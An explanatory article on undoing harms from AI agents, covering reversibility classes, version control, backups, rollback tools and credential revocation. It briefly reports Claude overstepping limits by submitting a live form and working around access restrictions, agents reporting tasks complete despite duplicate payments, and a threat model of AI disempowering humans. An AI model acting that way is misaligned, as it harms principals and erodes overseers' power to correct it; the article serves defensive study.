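# Reversibility and recoverability of harms from deployed AI agents

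## What does it mean to undo what an AI agent has done?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running code, calling an online service or sending a message, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Agents now edit software, run databases, answer customers and spend money, and some of what they do is wrong or forbidden. Reversibility is the extent to which people can restore what an agent affected to its earlier state. Recoverability is broader because it also includes partial repairs. Both matter for practical reasons, such as a company wanting its data back. They also bear on the more speculative question of whether an AI system would have less reason to act against people if it expected them to undo its gains.

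### Tools, permissions and unauthorized actions

According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), an agent typically receives a task, reasons over it, calls tools, and then returns an answer or performs an action. The agent reaches the outside world through the tool calls. The model writes a tool's name and inputs, and ordinary software carries out the request. One common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets a program called a server list the tools it offers, such as querying a database or running a computation, and the model can pick among them without a person choosing each one.

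Some tools only read data, while others start payments, finalize bookings or change customer records. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *POLAR* that a single mistaken call to one of these can wipe out hours of correct work, and no amount of further reasoning repairs the damage.

An agent's principal is the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. Principals set permissions, which are rules about which files, accounts and tools the agent may use and when it must ask first. An action is unauthorized if it falls outside what the people responsible for the agent allowed, even if the agent is technically able to take it. For example, an agent may have a working password for a database it was told to leave alone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude submitted a sensitive form on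 a live website when it should not have, and elsewhere worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

An unauthorized action can be a mistake, as when an agent deletes a live database that it believes is a test copy. Defection is an unauthorized action that an agent takes knowingly, for ends its principals do not share. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction between misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, and mistakes, in which a system does not know that its output will lead to such harm. The paper uses "know" in a broad technical sense. A system knows if the reason for the harm lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the model could not state that reason and researchers would have to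 find it in the model's internal activity. Misalignment in this sense is broader than defection because it includes flattery of users and biased loan decisions, which need not involve any plan.

A bad result does not show whether an agent had an accident or pursued a wrong goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that almost any harmful consequence can look "unintended" in hindsight unless someone specified the intention beforehand. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) approaches the problem statistically, splitting a model's error into squared bias (going wrong in a consistent direction) and variance (differing from one run to the next). Failures mostly due to variance resemble industrial accidents, while those mostly due to bias look like pursuit of a wrong goal. As models became more capable, their errors became more consistent on easy tasks and less consistent on hard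 ones, which doesn't settle what to expect from future agents.

Some cases fall between accident and sabotage. In cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude took actions the company called misaligned, but it kept trying to solve its assigned exercise except when it tried to halt the task, and it never tried to conceal evidence. Whether an agent acted knowingly matters little for the clean-up, because a backup works equally well after an accident and after sabotage. It matters a lot for deterrence, because only an agent that acts knowingly could take into account that its actions might be undone.

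### Restoration, compensation, containment and redress

In everyday speech "undoing" covers several remedies that leave people in quite different positions.

- **Restoration** returns the affected thing to its earlier state. An agent garbles a clause in a draft contract, and the owner reopens yesterday's version.
- **Compensation** is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message that follows a mistaken notification. The recipients have then read both.
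- **Containment** stops further harm and repairs nothing. An agent shares a folder of salary data through a public link, and an administrator switches the link off. Copies that strangers have already downloaded stay where they are.
- **Redress** is money or a court order that a harmed person obtains from whoever is responsible. An agent cancels a customer's flight, the plane fills up, and the customer gets the price of a new ticket out of the company that ran the agent.

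Computer scientists worked on the first two long before language models. In classical planning theory, as Kang and colleagues explain, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. In database research, Garcia-Molina and Salem described a form of compensation called the "saga" in 1987, in which software splits a long job into steps, pairs each step with a compensating one, and runs the compensating steps in reverse order after a failure.

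*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes two things to roll back after an agent acts: the agent's context, which is the running text the model works from, and the state of the world. Software can always roll back the context by cutting it short, but this does not change the world. If an agent sends an email and the record is then cut from its context, the email has still been sent, and the agent might well send it again. Even rollback of an agent's stored state is uncommon. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and call it "the rarest capability". They found that research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving state than on recovering it.

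### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents the most detailed scheme for rating individual agent actions. It sorts actions into classes from R0 to R4 and suggests a rule for how freely an agent may act in each class.

| Class | What puts an action there | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes, within a stated boundary | Act alone |
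| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state exists, the principal can write it back, and nobody outside the principal's control has observed the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the principal accepts, at a bounded and knowable cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state belong here | Ask every time |
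| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence beyond recall or compensation | Never act alone |

Each class describes a tool call that succeeds as requested, so the scheme does not cover malfunctioning tools. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. The software assigns R4 to any call it does not recognize, though a person may still approve an R4 action.

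R1 is the demanding class because exact restoration has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, through a version history or a copy made before the call. The principal must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first requirement by holding a complete record of the old state, but still give nobody the authority to restore it, and it does nothing about outsiders who have already seen the changed state.

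### Why a tool's name does not settle the matter

When an agent edits a private project plan, the edit is R1 if the software saved a copy first and the owner can write it back. Without that copy, the old text is lost, and under Waghmare and Sufi's rules the same edit with the same tool falls back to R4. If the agent sends the plan to a client who reads it, that is also R4, even if the record is perfect and the sender can delete the stored message, because the client already knows what the plan says.

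The class is a forecast, fixed before the call runs. A message to an outsider gets R4 even if the sender ends up deleting it before anyone opens it. In that case, the sender acted within the recovery window, the time after an action during which restoration or reversal is still possible. The window may close within seconds for a message, while for a file it lasts as long as the saved copy does. Restoring that copy gets riskier once a colleague has built on the changed version, as the paper's file, Git and database experiments confirm.

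Server developers can label their MCP tools as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only hints, according to the project's own blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes, the result differed from their own label for 118 of 481 comparable tools. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the translation cannot express compensation. Some of the difficulty also comes from the inputs, since a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can still call a function that changes something.

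Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the circumstances. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored one from a rich-text editor. The setups differed in more than the browser, so these results don't rank the browsers. The agent's earlier steps also matter. Once the agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software raises the rating to R4 for any call in that session that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

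*Revisable by Design* takes a simpler approach and gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which is fixed by the task's tools and known before the agent starts. This ratio may be an adequate first guess, but it can't reflect whether the copy was actually made or whether the client has read the message.

### Reversible harm and harmless irreversibility

Reversibility and severity are different properties, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent changes a setting and a clinic's phone line goes dead for a morning. A technician can restore the setting exactly, but that doesn't help anyone who called during an emergency and got no answer. If an agent emails a customer "Thanks, see you Tuesday", the action is irreversible by the strict standard of disclosure, but it is inconsequential. Waghmare and Sufi state that their classes do not replace an assessment of severity,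 and that an action that can be compensated for can still hurt people before the compensation arrives.

Nor does irreversibility show that an action is unwanted. Kang and colleagues built a gate, also called POLAR, that looks for a sequence of steps to reverse each proposed call and scores every step between 0 and 1. The sequence π gets the score of its weakest step u:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

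One irreversible step brings the whole score to zero, and the gate refuses anything below 0.80. In tests with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, average task reward rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The most likely explanation is that customers often ask for things that are hard to undo, and a gate that checks only reversibility refuses them, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The results show that recoverability, authorization and safety need separate checks, but not that the gate failed at its purpose, because task reward is a poor measure of harm prevented.

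### What the registry counts

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. R4, the highest class, contains about a fifth of all the tools and over half of those that change anything.

The registry counts each tool once, however often agents call it, so this does not mean that a fifth of what agents do is irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which looked at actual use, put the share of irreversible actions at 0.8%. The registry labels are also drafts, prepared with AI assistance, and they describe what a tool would do if it worked as intended. An R4 label does not indicate whether the effect would hurt anyone.

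To review those labels, Sufi, one of the two authors, went through 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. This match rate of about half understates agreement across the registry, because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, and those are the contested classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the rate to roughly 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because for 139 of the tools Sufi approved in batches the ratings an AI system had proposed. Without independent raters, there is no way to tell which set of labels is closer to the truth.

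Of the 31 tools that the registry classed as restorable, the review left only one in that class. It moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The differences depended partly on whether an outsider might have observed the change and on who could carry out the recovery, which are two of the three requirements for exact restoration. A general claim that a tool is fully restorable seems hard to defend once someone asks about the circumstances. Neither the 115 nor the 75 measures how often agents cause harm.

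### Irreversible outcomes and corrective power

Suppose an agent wipes the only copy of a company's archive. This outcome is irreversible because the archive cannot be recovered. The company can still find out what happened, shut the agent down, revoke its access, claim damages and run the next agent under tighter rules. It has kept its corrective power, the continuing ability to notice, stop, undo and penalize what an AI system does.

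An AI system could in principle attack that ability itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* names as its greatest concern a powerful system that pursues a long-term goal it knows people do not want, and deliberately disempowers humans to reach it. A decisive opportunity is a chance to take an action that, if it succeeds, permanently removes people's power to make corrections. The R0 to R4 scale was designed for approving single tool calls and has no separate level for this, so a trivial email to a customer, the wiped archive and a successful seizure of control would all be R4. But R1, R2 and R3 apply only if someone is still able to carry out the recovery, and a system that successfully used a decisive opportunity would leave no one able to do so.

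## What can version control, backups and rollback restore?

Restoring something requires an older copy that the agent's action did not change or delete. Ordinary tools routinely make such copies of code, documents and databases, and most of these tools are older than AI agents. They differ in how often they save copies, how long they keep them and who can delete them.

### Git history

Most software projects use Git for version control. Each time someone commits, Git stores the state of the project's tracked files and the identifier of the previous commit, so the commits form a chain back to the start of the project. A branch is a movable label on the newest commit in a chain.

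Suppose an agent commits a bad change to a payroll script, and two colleagues then commit good work on top of it. The owner can revert the agent's commit, which adds a new commit that undoes the change and leaves the colleagues' commits in place. If the colleagues edited the same lines, Git stops and a person has to resolve the conflict. The owner could instead reset the branch to the commit before the agent's, which restores the old state but also drops the colleagues' work from the branch. The dropped commits stay on the owner's disk at first because Git keeps a local log of where each branch used to point. By default, Git keeps the log entries for dropped commits for 30 days, after which routine clean-up can delete the commits themselves.

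Git can reliably restore only what someone has committed. If an agent wipes a folder containing a day of uncommitted edits, restoring the latest commit brings back the previous day's version. Git also has no record of files it is set to ignore, which often include local databases and configuration files.

Teams share their commits through a copy on a server, and an agent with enough permission can "force-push", replacing the server's branch with an altered chain of commits. The old commits usually survive in a colleague's copy of the project, and the colleague can push them back. If the only other copy was in the agent's own workspace, recovery depends on whether the server has deleted the old commits yet. Owners can prevent the problem by blocking force-pushes on important branches.

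*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test task in which an agent has two legitimate jobs that can conflict. It must purge committed passwords from a project's entire history, and it must rescue teammates' unfinished work, which survives only as old commits that no branch points to. Purging the passwords means discarding old commits. If the agent does that before putting the teammates' work back on a branch, the work is permanently lost, even though each command was a normal part of the job.

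### Snapshots, delayed deletion and backups

A snapshot preserves the state of a disk or folder at one moment. Storage systems usually save space by keeping the old version of a block of data only when something is about to overwrite it. To recover a file, an administrator opens the snapshot and copies the file out. Snapshots taken on the hour can't restore a document that someone wrote at 10:10 and an agent deleted at 10:40, and a snapshot stored on the disk it protects may be lost with it.

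With delayed deletion, as in a recycle bin, the service at first only hides a deleted item, and the owner can restore it for a set period, often 30 days. An agent with permission to empty the bin can end this period early. The bin also protects only against deletion. If an agent replaces every address in a customer list with a blank, it has deleted no file, so the owner can't restore the addresses from the bin unless the service also keeps old versions there or elsewhere.

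Point-in-time recovery can restore a database to a chosen moment, such as one minute before the damage. A database such as PostgreSQL writes each change to a log before it changes the stored data. Administrators can load an earlier full copy onto a fresh server and replay the log up to the moment they choose. They need an unbroken log from the time of the copy, and many services delete old log entries after some days or weeks. They also need to work out when the damage began, because a replay that runs too far repeats it. A live replica cannot replace this process because it normally copies a deletion within seconds.

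A separate backup is a copy held under an account that the agent's credentials cannot open, ideally with a lock that stops anyone from deleting it before a set date. To restore the data, administrators load the copy into a clean system, check it and switch over. This is the best protection against an agent that has full control of the main account, but one mistake can destroy both the data and the backup if the agent finds a token that also works on the backup storage, or if deleting a database automatically deletes its backups. A company can also discover the damage too late. If it keeps only the last 14 nightly copies and notices after three weeks, it no longer has a copy from before the damage.

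### What it costs to go back

Suppose a shop backs up its database every night at 02:00. At 14:00 an agent garbles the product table, and at 17:00 the staff notice. Loading the nightly backup repairs the product table but throws away 15 hours of orders, address changes and everything else in the database. If the last good copy dates from $t_c$, the damage from $t_d$ and its discovery from $t_n$, the loss has two parts:

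$$t_n - t_c = (t_d - t_c) + (t_n - t_d) = 12\text{ hours} + 3\text{ hours}$$

More frequent copies shrink only the first part. With point-in-time recovery, the shop can return to 13:59 and keep nearly all the changes from the 12 hours before the damage, but it still loses the legitimate changes made in the three hours afterward. To shorten the second part, the shop has to notice the damage sooner or stop people from writing to the database once it suspects a problem.

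The shop can avoid most of the loss by merging. It loads the 13:59 copy onto a second server and compares it with the current database, which stays in place. If the agent touched only the product table, the staff can take that table from the copy and keep the current orders. Someone then has to carry over any products that employees added after 14:00, because the copy lacks them. If an employee also edited a product that the agent had garbled, a person may have to decide which values are right. Even after a perfect merge, the shop must still decide what to do about customers who bought at garbled prices that afternoon. Their orders are accurate records of real sales, so the shop can only honor them or cancel them with an apology.

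### Later work in the recovery experiments

Waghmare and Sufi, whose R0 to R4 classes rate how reversible a tool call is, tested the same problem on a small scale. They took four text files that differed in character set and line endings, let an agent edit them, and tried three ways of undoing the edit. The first restores the whole saved file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, uses the saved original and the agent's version to remove the agent's change from the current file. They tried each method on each file in four scenarios, which gave 48 observations, and all four files behaved alike in every scenario.

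| Scenario | Whole file | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person | Left for a person |
| Software cannot save a copy first | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

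Only 36 of the 48 observations involve recovery, because in the last scenario the software blocked the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had done any. This follows from how the procedure works, so the result demonstrates the danger but doesn't estimate how often it occurs. The experiment ran the edits one after another and did not test what happens if someone writes to the file during the recovery.

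A second experiment put six tools for Git and SQLite (a small database that runs inside other programs) through 16 scenarios with two texts each, for 32 observations. The standard way to undo a Git commit, a "soft reset", restored everything the researchers measured after an ordinary commit, but not after a commit that completed a merge of two branches. In that case, the reset brought back the files and the branch label but not the markers that show a merge is under way. A new commit would then normally record the combined files as ordinary work, with no link to the second branch. Waghmare and Sufi had labeled the commit tool restorable in their registry, and they treat this exception as evidence that the label needs a condition.

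When a contributor had committed after the agent, the command to go back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file was still on disk. A simple check prevented this by stopping the rollback if the newest commit was not the agent's.

In one of the database tests, an agent creates a table, someone adds a row to it, and the undo procedure deletes the table. This returns the database to its original state but loses the added row, so a test that only compares the database with its original state would pass this recovery. Undoing changes to existing rows went better. The undo procedure for these was a reverse update that writes back the saved old value only if the row still holds what the agent wrote. It restored the old value when people had edited other rows and did nothing when someone had since changed the same row.

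Saving the old state first is not always possible. Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, which included 59 additions to files. Only 15 met their conditions for treating a private saved copy as enough for full restoration. In a simulation, all 15 could be restored exactly.

### Compensating steps

Many tasks cross several systems, and no single backup covers a flight booking at one company and a hotel booking at another. Garcia-Molina and Salem's saga, with its paired compensating steps, dealt with a related difficulty inside databases. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing, and it may lock the records involved until the transaction ends. With a job that runs for hours, this can block everyone else. In a saga each short transaction $T_i$ takes effect immediately, and the system guarantees one of two histories, where $C_i$ compensates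 for $T_i$:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$$

An agent might book a flight and then a hotel, but find no rental car. The saga then cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveler again has no bookings, but may have paid a cancellation fee, and another customer may have seen the flight as full in the meantime. Other people can see and act on every intermediate state because the saga releases its locks early. A compensating step can also fail, for instance because the hotel's free cancellation period has ended.

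Chang and Geng's SagaLLM (2025) applies this pattern to groups of language-model agents. According to Kang and colleagues, it generates the compensating actions while planning the workflow. The compensation therefore depends on the quality of the logic that the model wrote. STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues (2026), repairs faults in cloud services. It groups repair steps into limited transactions, each with a checkpoint, and an "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken. The Undo Agent reverses a group of changes or lets it stand depending on a numerical measure of severity. This suits infrastructure, where an operator can often set a configuration back to its previous value, but it would be less useful for an agent that sends emails.

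Kang and colleagues object that both systems reveal the actual recovery path only after the agent has acted. Their gate, POLAR, looks for the path beforehand. For each tool that changes something, a person records what could undo it: an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under some condition, or a compensation with a known loss. A tool that uses something up or affects the outside world scores zero. When the agent proposes a call, the software checks these entries against the current records, works backward to assemble an undo sequence, and scores it. If it finds no sequence, it refuses the call. POLAR never runs the sequence, so nobody has shown that it would succeed.

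The customer-service tests also included two other safety methods, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model, company and method. On airline tasks, POLAR raised the average reward by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but lowered it for the two strongest. POLAR beat the ungated agent in eight of the 18 pairings of model and company, and a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation method did so in seven.

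POLAR's airline gains may come from blocking changes in general, with the search for an undo path adding little or nothing. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so this version blocked nearly every change. It still raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for full POLAR in a comparable run.

### Rewinding the agent together with its files

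Zhuang and colleagues' system, also called AgentRewind, does carry out its recoveries. Each time the model makes a decision, the software saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the state of its workspace folder. An agent that concludes it is stuck can call a rewind tool, choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the context and files, and adds the note to the restored context so that the agent does not repeat the mistake.

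To test this, Zhuang and colleagues built a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checks in order. After each submission, the program reports only the first requirement the agent failed, and the run ends if the agent fails the same one five times in a row. Rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Two other agent programs built around the same model gained 23.2 and 15.8 percentage points. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

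In one task, the agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalog a set of files, six of which were malformed on purpose and had to stay that way. The agent ran the catalog program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. Without rewinding, it later made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Across 26 attempts, a version that restarted from the beginning after each failure always recovered the original files but also lost the finished repairs. AgentRewind returned to a checkpoint just before the catalog step, keeping both the repairs and the original files.

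Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each from identical copies. Agents that kept working without rewinding completed 8% of them, and agents that could rewind completed 30%, so most of the runs still failed even when rewinding was available.

Disabling either of two parts of AgentRewind made agents less successful than those with no rewinding at all, which succeeded 62.2% of the time. When AgentRewind restored the context but left the files as they were, success fell to 43.9%, probably because the agent's context no longer included changes that were still in the files. Without the note about the failed attempt, success was 51.2%.

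These experiments measure whether agents finish tasks, and the agents had a checker telling them that something was wrong. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, point out that AgentRewind relies mainly on the agent to start a recovery. In their method, a model also reviews the run at intervals, or sooner if the run shows signs of trouble, and can order a rollback that the agent did not request. This method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods they compared it with. Who starts the recovery would matter even more if an agent defected, because an agent that knowingly caused damage would have little reason to call the rewind tool.

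Rewinding an agent also does not fix a mistake that was there from the start. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the point where the error entered. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before that point would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread to state that the agents shared. A language model annotated the transcripts, no human checked a sample, and nobody reran the agents to test whether restoring them would have worked. Still, the finding fits the drop that Zhuang and colleagues saw when they removed the note.

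An error was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed it. The usual response was a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

### Effects outside the checkpoint

AgentRewind restores only the workspace folder, so it cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied happened in sandboxes and did not damage outside systems, so their figure of 35 in 95 does not measure recovery of those systems. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. That count includes correcting an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect on the outside world, which the survey calls "rarer still". The survey counts research papers, so companies may have recovery procedures that it misses.

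Restoring a checkpoint can even add to the damage. Suppose the software saves a checkpoint, the agent pays a supplier's $1,200 invoice, and the bank completes the payment. A later step then crashes, and the software restores the checkpoint, in which the invoice is still unpaid. The agent pays it again, so the supplier receives $2,400 even though every component worked as designed. Wu and colleagues (2026), whose security analysis Wang and colleagues summarize, demonstrated this kind of double payment in a study of five checkpoint-and-rollback frameworks. A restored checkpoint can also bring back a one-time approval that the agent has already used, or a permission that someone has since withdrawn.

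AgentRewind avoids part of this problem by reading everything before the chosen checkpoint from its log instead of running it again, so the rewind does not repeat those earlier calls. Calls made after the checkpoint remain dangerous because the restored context no longer contains them, and the agent has no record of them unless its note mentions them.

The standard defense against repeated requests is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. A service that supports these keys carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. Conventional software resends the same request, but a restored agent writes a new one, perhaps with a different description of the payment. If the software computes the key from the request's text, different wording produces a different key, and the service treats the request as new. *Engineering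 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tying the key to the logical task, so that a second attempt reuses the first attempt's key and a new task gets a new one. The record of keys must also be stored outside the checkpoint, or the restoration will erase it.

No large experiment has measured how often restored agents repeat outside actions. Two benchmarks cover a closely related situation, in which an agent sends a request, gets no answer and must decide whether to try again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated an outside effect in 53% of trials. Adding keys reduced this only to 45%, because services supported them in just three of the 12 tasks. The main study used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, so these rates are a poor guide to stronger agents.

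In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models and found that how often they duplicated an action depended heavily on why no confirmation had arrived. If the request had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. If the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56%. If the network had delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its principal would probably learn of a duplicate payment from another source.

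Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose a payment request gets no answer. It may be lost and never run, or it may be slow and run after a delay $\delta$. Every check gives the same result in both cases until the slow request takes effect and becomes visible. An agent that always finishes the job when the request is lost must send a second one within some time $T$. If new payments take up to $\lambda$ to show up in the records, and $\delta > T + \lambda$, the agent will have seen the same evidence when the request is slow, so it will send a second one then too, and the supplier will be paid twice. Waiting longer helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When every service in Li's test accepted keys, agents nearly always used them, and the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

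Preventing a duplicate doesn't show whether the first attempt worked. In the experiments reported in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), uncertain outcomes stayed uncertain unless the software queried the outside service. The tested system records each action before sending it, and after a failure it looks up what happened.

Newer designs try to extend rollback to outside effects. Cordon, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues review, holds outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. A message is easy to cancel until it is released. Another system, Planarian, records a compensating action for each change the agent makes on a remote system and runs those actions when someone rolls the agent back. This works only if the remote service offers such an action and the action succeeds.

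## What does revoking an agent's credentials achieve?

Restoring a deleted database does little good if the agent can delete it again. The owner can prevent a repeat by revoking the agent's credentials, a form of containment that makes services stop accepting them.

### How an agent gets its credentials

A credential is something a service accepts as proof of who is making a request or what they may do. People mostly use passwords, while programs often use an API key, a long string that they send with every request and that may work for years unless someone cancels it. An access token is usually narrower. A server issues it after a login, and it permits certain actions, called its scope, for a limited time. A calendar agent, for example, might hold a token that lets it read appointments but not change them. According to IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, before tokens became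 common, website operators would ask users for their password to another site, log in as them and take whatever data the operators thought they needed.

Many services issue tokens through the OAuth standard. The user approves a request once, and the program receives an access token and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. This lets an agent keep working for weeks after one approval. OAuth is also the main way of authorizing agents under the Model Context Protocol, according to a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

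An agent can have its own account or act through someone else's. If an employee connects an agent to their mailbox, the agent acts on the employee's behalf, and the mail service may record its messages as the employee's. Revocation is easier when the agent has its own account, because an administrator can close it without locking out the employee and can see in the logs whether the agent or the employee took an action. Booth and colleagues list existing standards that could help, including one for removing an identity from many systems at once. But they also ask readers how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, so NIST was still looking for an answer in February 2026. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, and that November Galluzzo (2026) was still presenting the next steps in a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

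### Cutting off access step by step

Someone first has to notice the misuse. They then identify every credential involved, including tokens, keys in the agent's configuration files and any other secrets the agent could read. They invalidate each one and also end live sessions, because some services check a credential only at login and then leave the connection open. Finally, they issue replacements to the people and programs that still need access. Replacing a credential and canceling the old one is called rotation.

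A company revoking credentials can easily miss one. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials exposed in web applications, warns that software builds can put the same secret into the live system and every test system. Replacing only the live system's copy leaves the test systems open, so the paper recommends rotating all the copies at once and removing the secret from the build process. *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*, from Akeyless, which sells credential management, describes a breach at the internet company Cloudflare. Staff rotated credentials after an earlier theft but overlooked several, and attackers later used those to enter internal systems.

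*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardized how programs invalidate OAuth tokens. The program that holds a token sends it over an encrypted connection to the authorization server, which issues tokens. The server checks that the token belongs to that program and invalidates it immediately, although the change may take a while to reach other servers. Servers must support revocation for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. If they support both, revoking a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens based on the same approval. Revoking an access token need not invalidate the refresh token, so an administrator who wants to stop renewals has to make sure the refresh token is invalidated too.

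When asked to revoke a token, the server reports success even if the submitted token was already invalid, so a success message does not confirm that the right token was revoked. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the sender of the request must assume that the token still works.

Lodderstedt and colleagues had in mind logouts and uninstalled apps, where the program holding the token cooperates. The owner of a misbehaving agent shouldn't rely on the agent's software to request revocation of its tokens. Tiloca notes in *Notification of Revoked Tokens in ACE* (2025) that OAuth still specifies only revocation requested by the program holding the token. Users can withdraw their approval and servers can cancel tokens for security reasons, but the controls for this differ between services. A company therefore needs to know in advance where to find them for each service its agents use.

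### Tokens that work until they expire

Whether revocation takes effect at once depends on how services check tokens. In one design, the token is a reference, and the service checks it with the authorization server at each request, so a revoked token fails the next time the agent presents it. In the other, the token itself contains the permissions, the expiry time and a digital signature. The service can check the signature without contacting the authorization server, which saves a network request, but it may keep accepting the token after it has been revoked. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, guidance for research networks, makes the same point about signed tokens.

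*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is draft NIST guidance for US federal agencies and their cloud providers. It describes cutting off all of a user's tokens in such systems as "extremely complicated if not technically impossible". It recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour and be renewed with refresh tokens, so that the provider can stop renewals without having to make every access token revocable. Providers must also be able to end sessions when they suspect a compromise. For refresh tokens that software uses without a person present, the draft recommends further safeguards, such as monitoring for signs of theft and accepting requests only from registered devices.

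Under the draft, providers should also limit each token to the minimum scope needed and specify in it the service it is for, so that other services reject it. An overly broad token was one factor in the PocketOS case, described later.

If providers can't wait for signed tokens to expire, they can take the more drastic step of withdrawing the signing key from the published list that services consult. Once services update their copies of the list, they will reject every token signed with that key, including those of users who did nothing wrong.

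### Twenty minutes with a one-hour token

Suppose a shop's agent receives an access token at 14:00 that expires at 15:00. At 14:10 it deletes the orders table, which takes three seconds. An employee notices at 14:30 and immediately revokes both the access token and the refresh token. The table shows what would happen to four harmful calls, assuming the authorization server records the revocation without delay.

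| Time | Agent's call | Service asks the authorization server | Service checks only signature and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | Deletes the orders table | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 14:25 | Emails 300 customers | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 14:45 | Deletes the invoices table | Fails | Succeeds |
| 15:05 | Deletes the products table | Fails | Fails |

If $t_m$ is the time of the first misuse, $t_r$ the revocation and $t_e$ the token's expiry, the agent can do damage for

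$$t_r - t_m = 20\text{ minutes} \qquad \text{or} \qquad t_e - t_m = 50\text{ minutes}$$

depending on whether the service asks the authorization server. With a five-minute token, the 50 minutes would shrink to at most 25, because the last token issued before the revocation would expire by 14:35. But the first 20 minutes would stay the same, since the agent's software could keep renewing the token until someone noticed.

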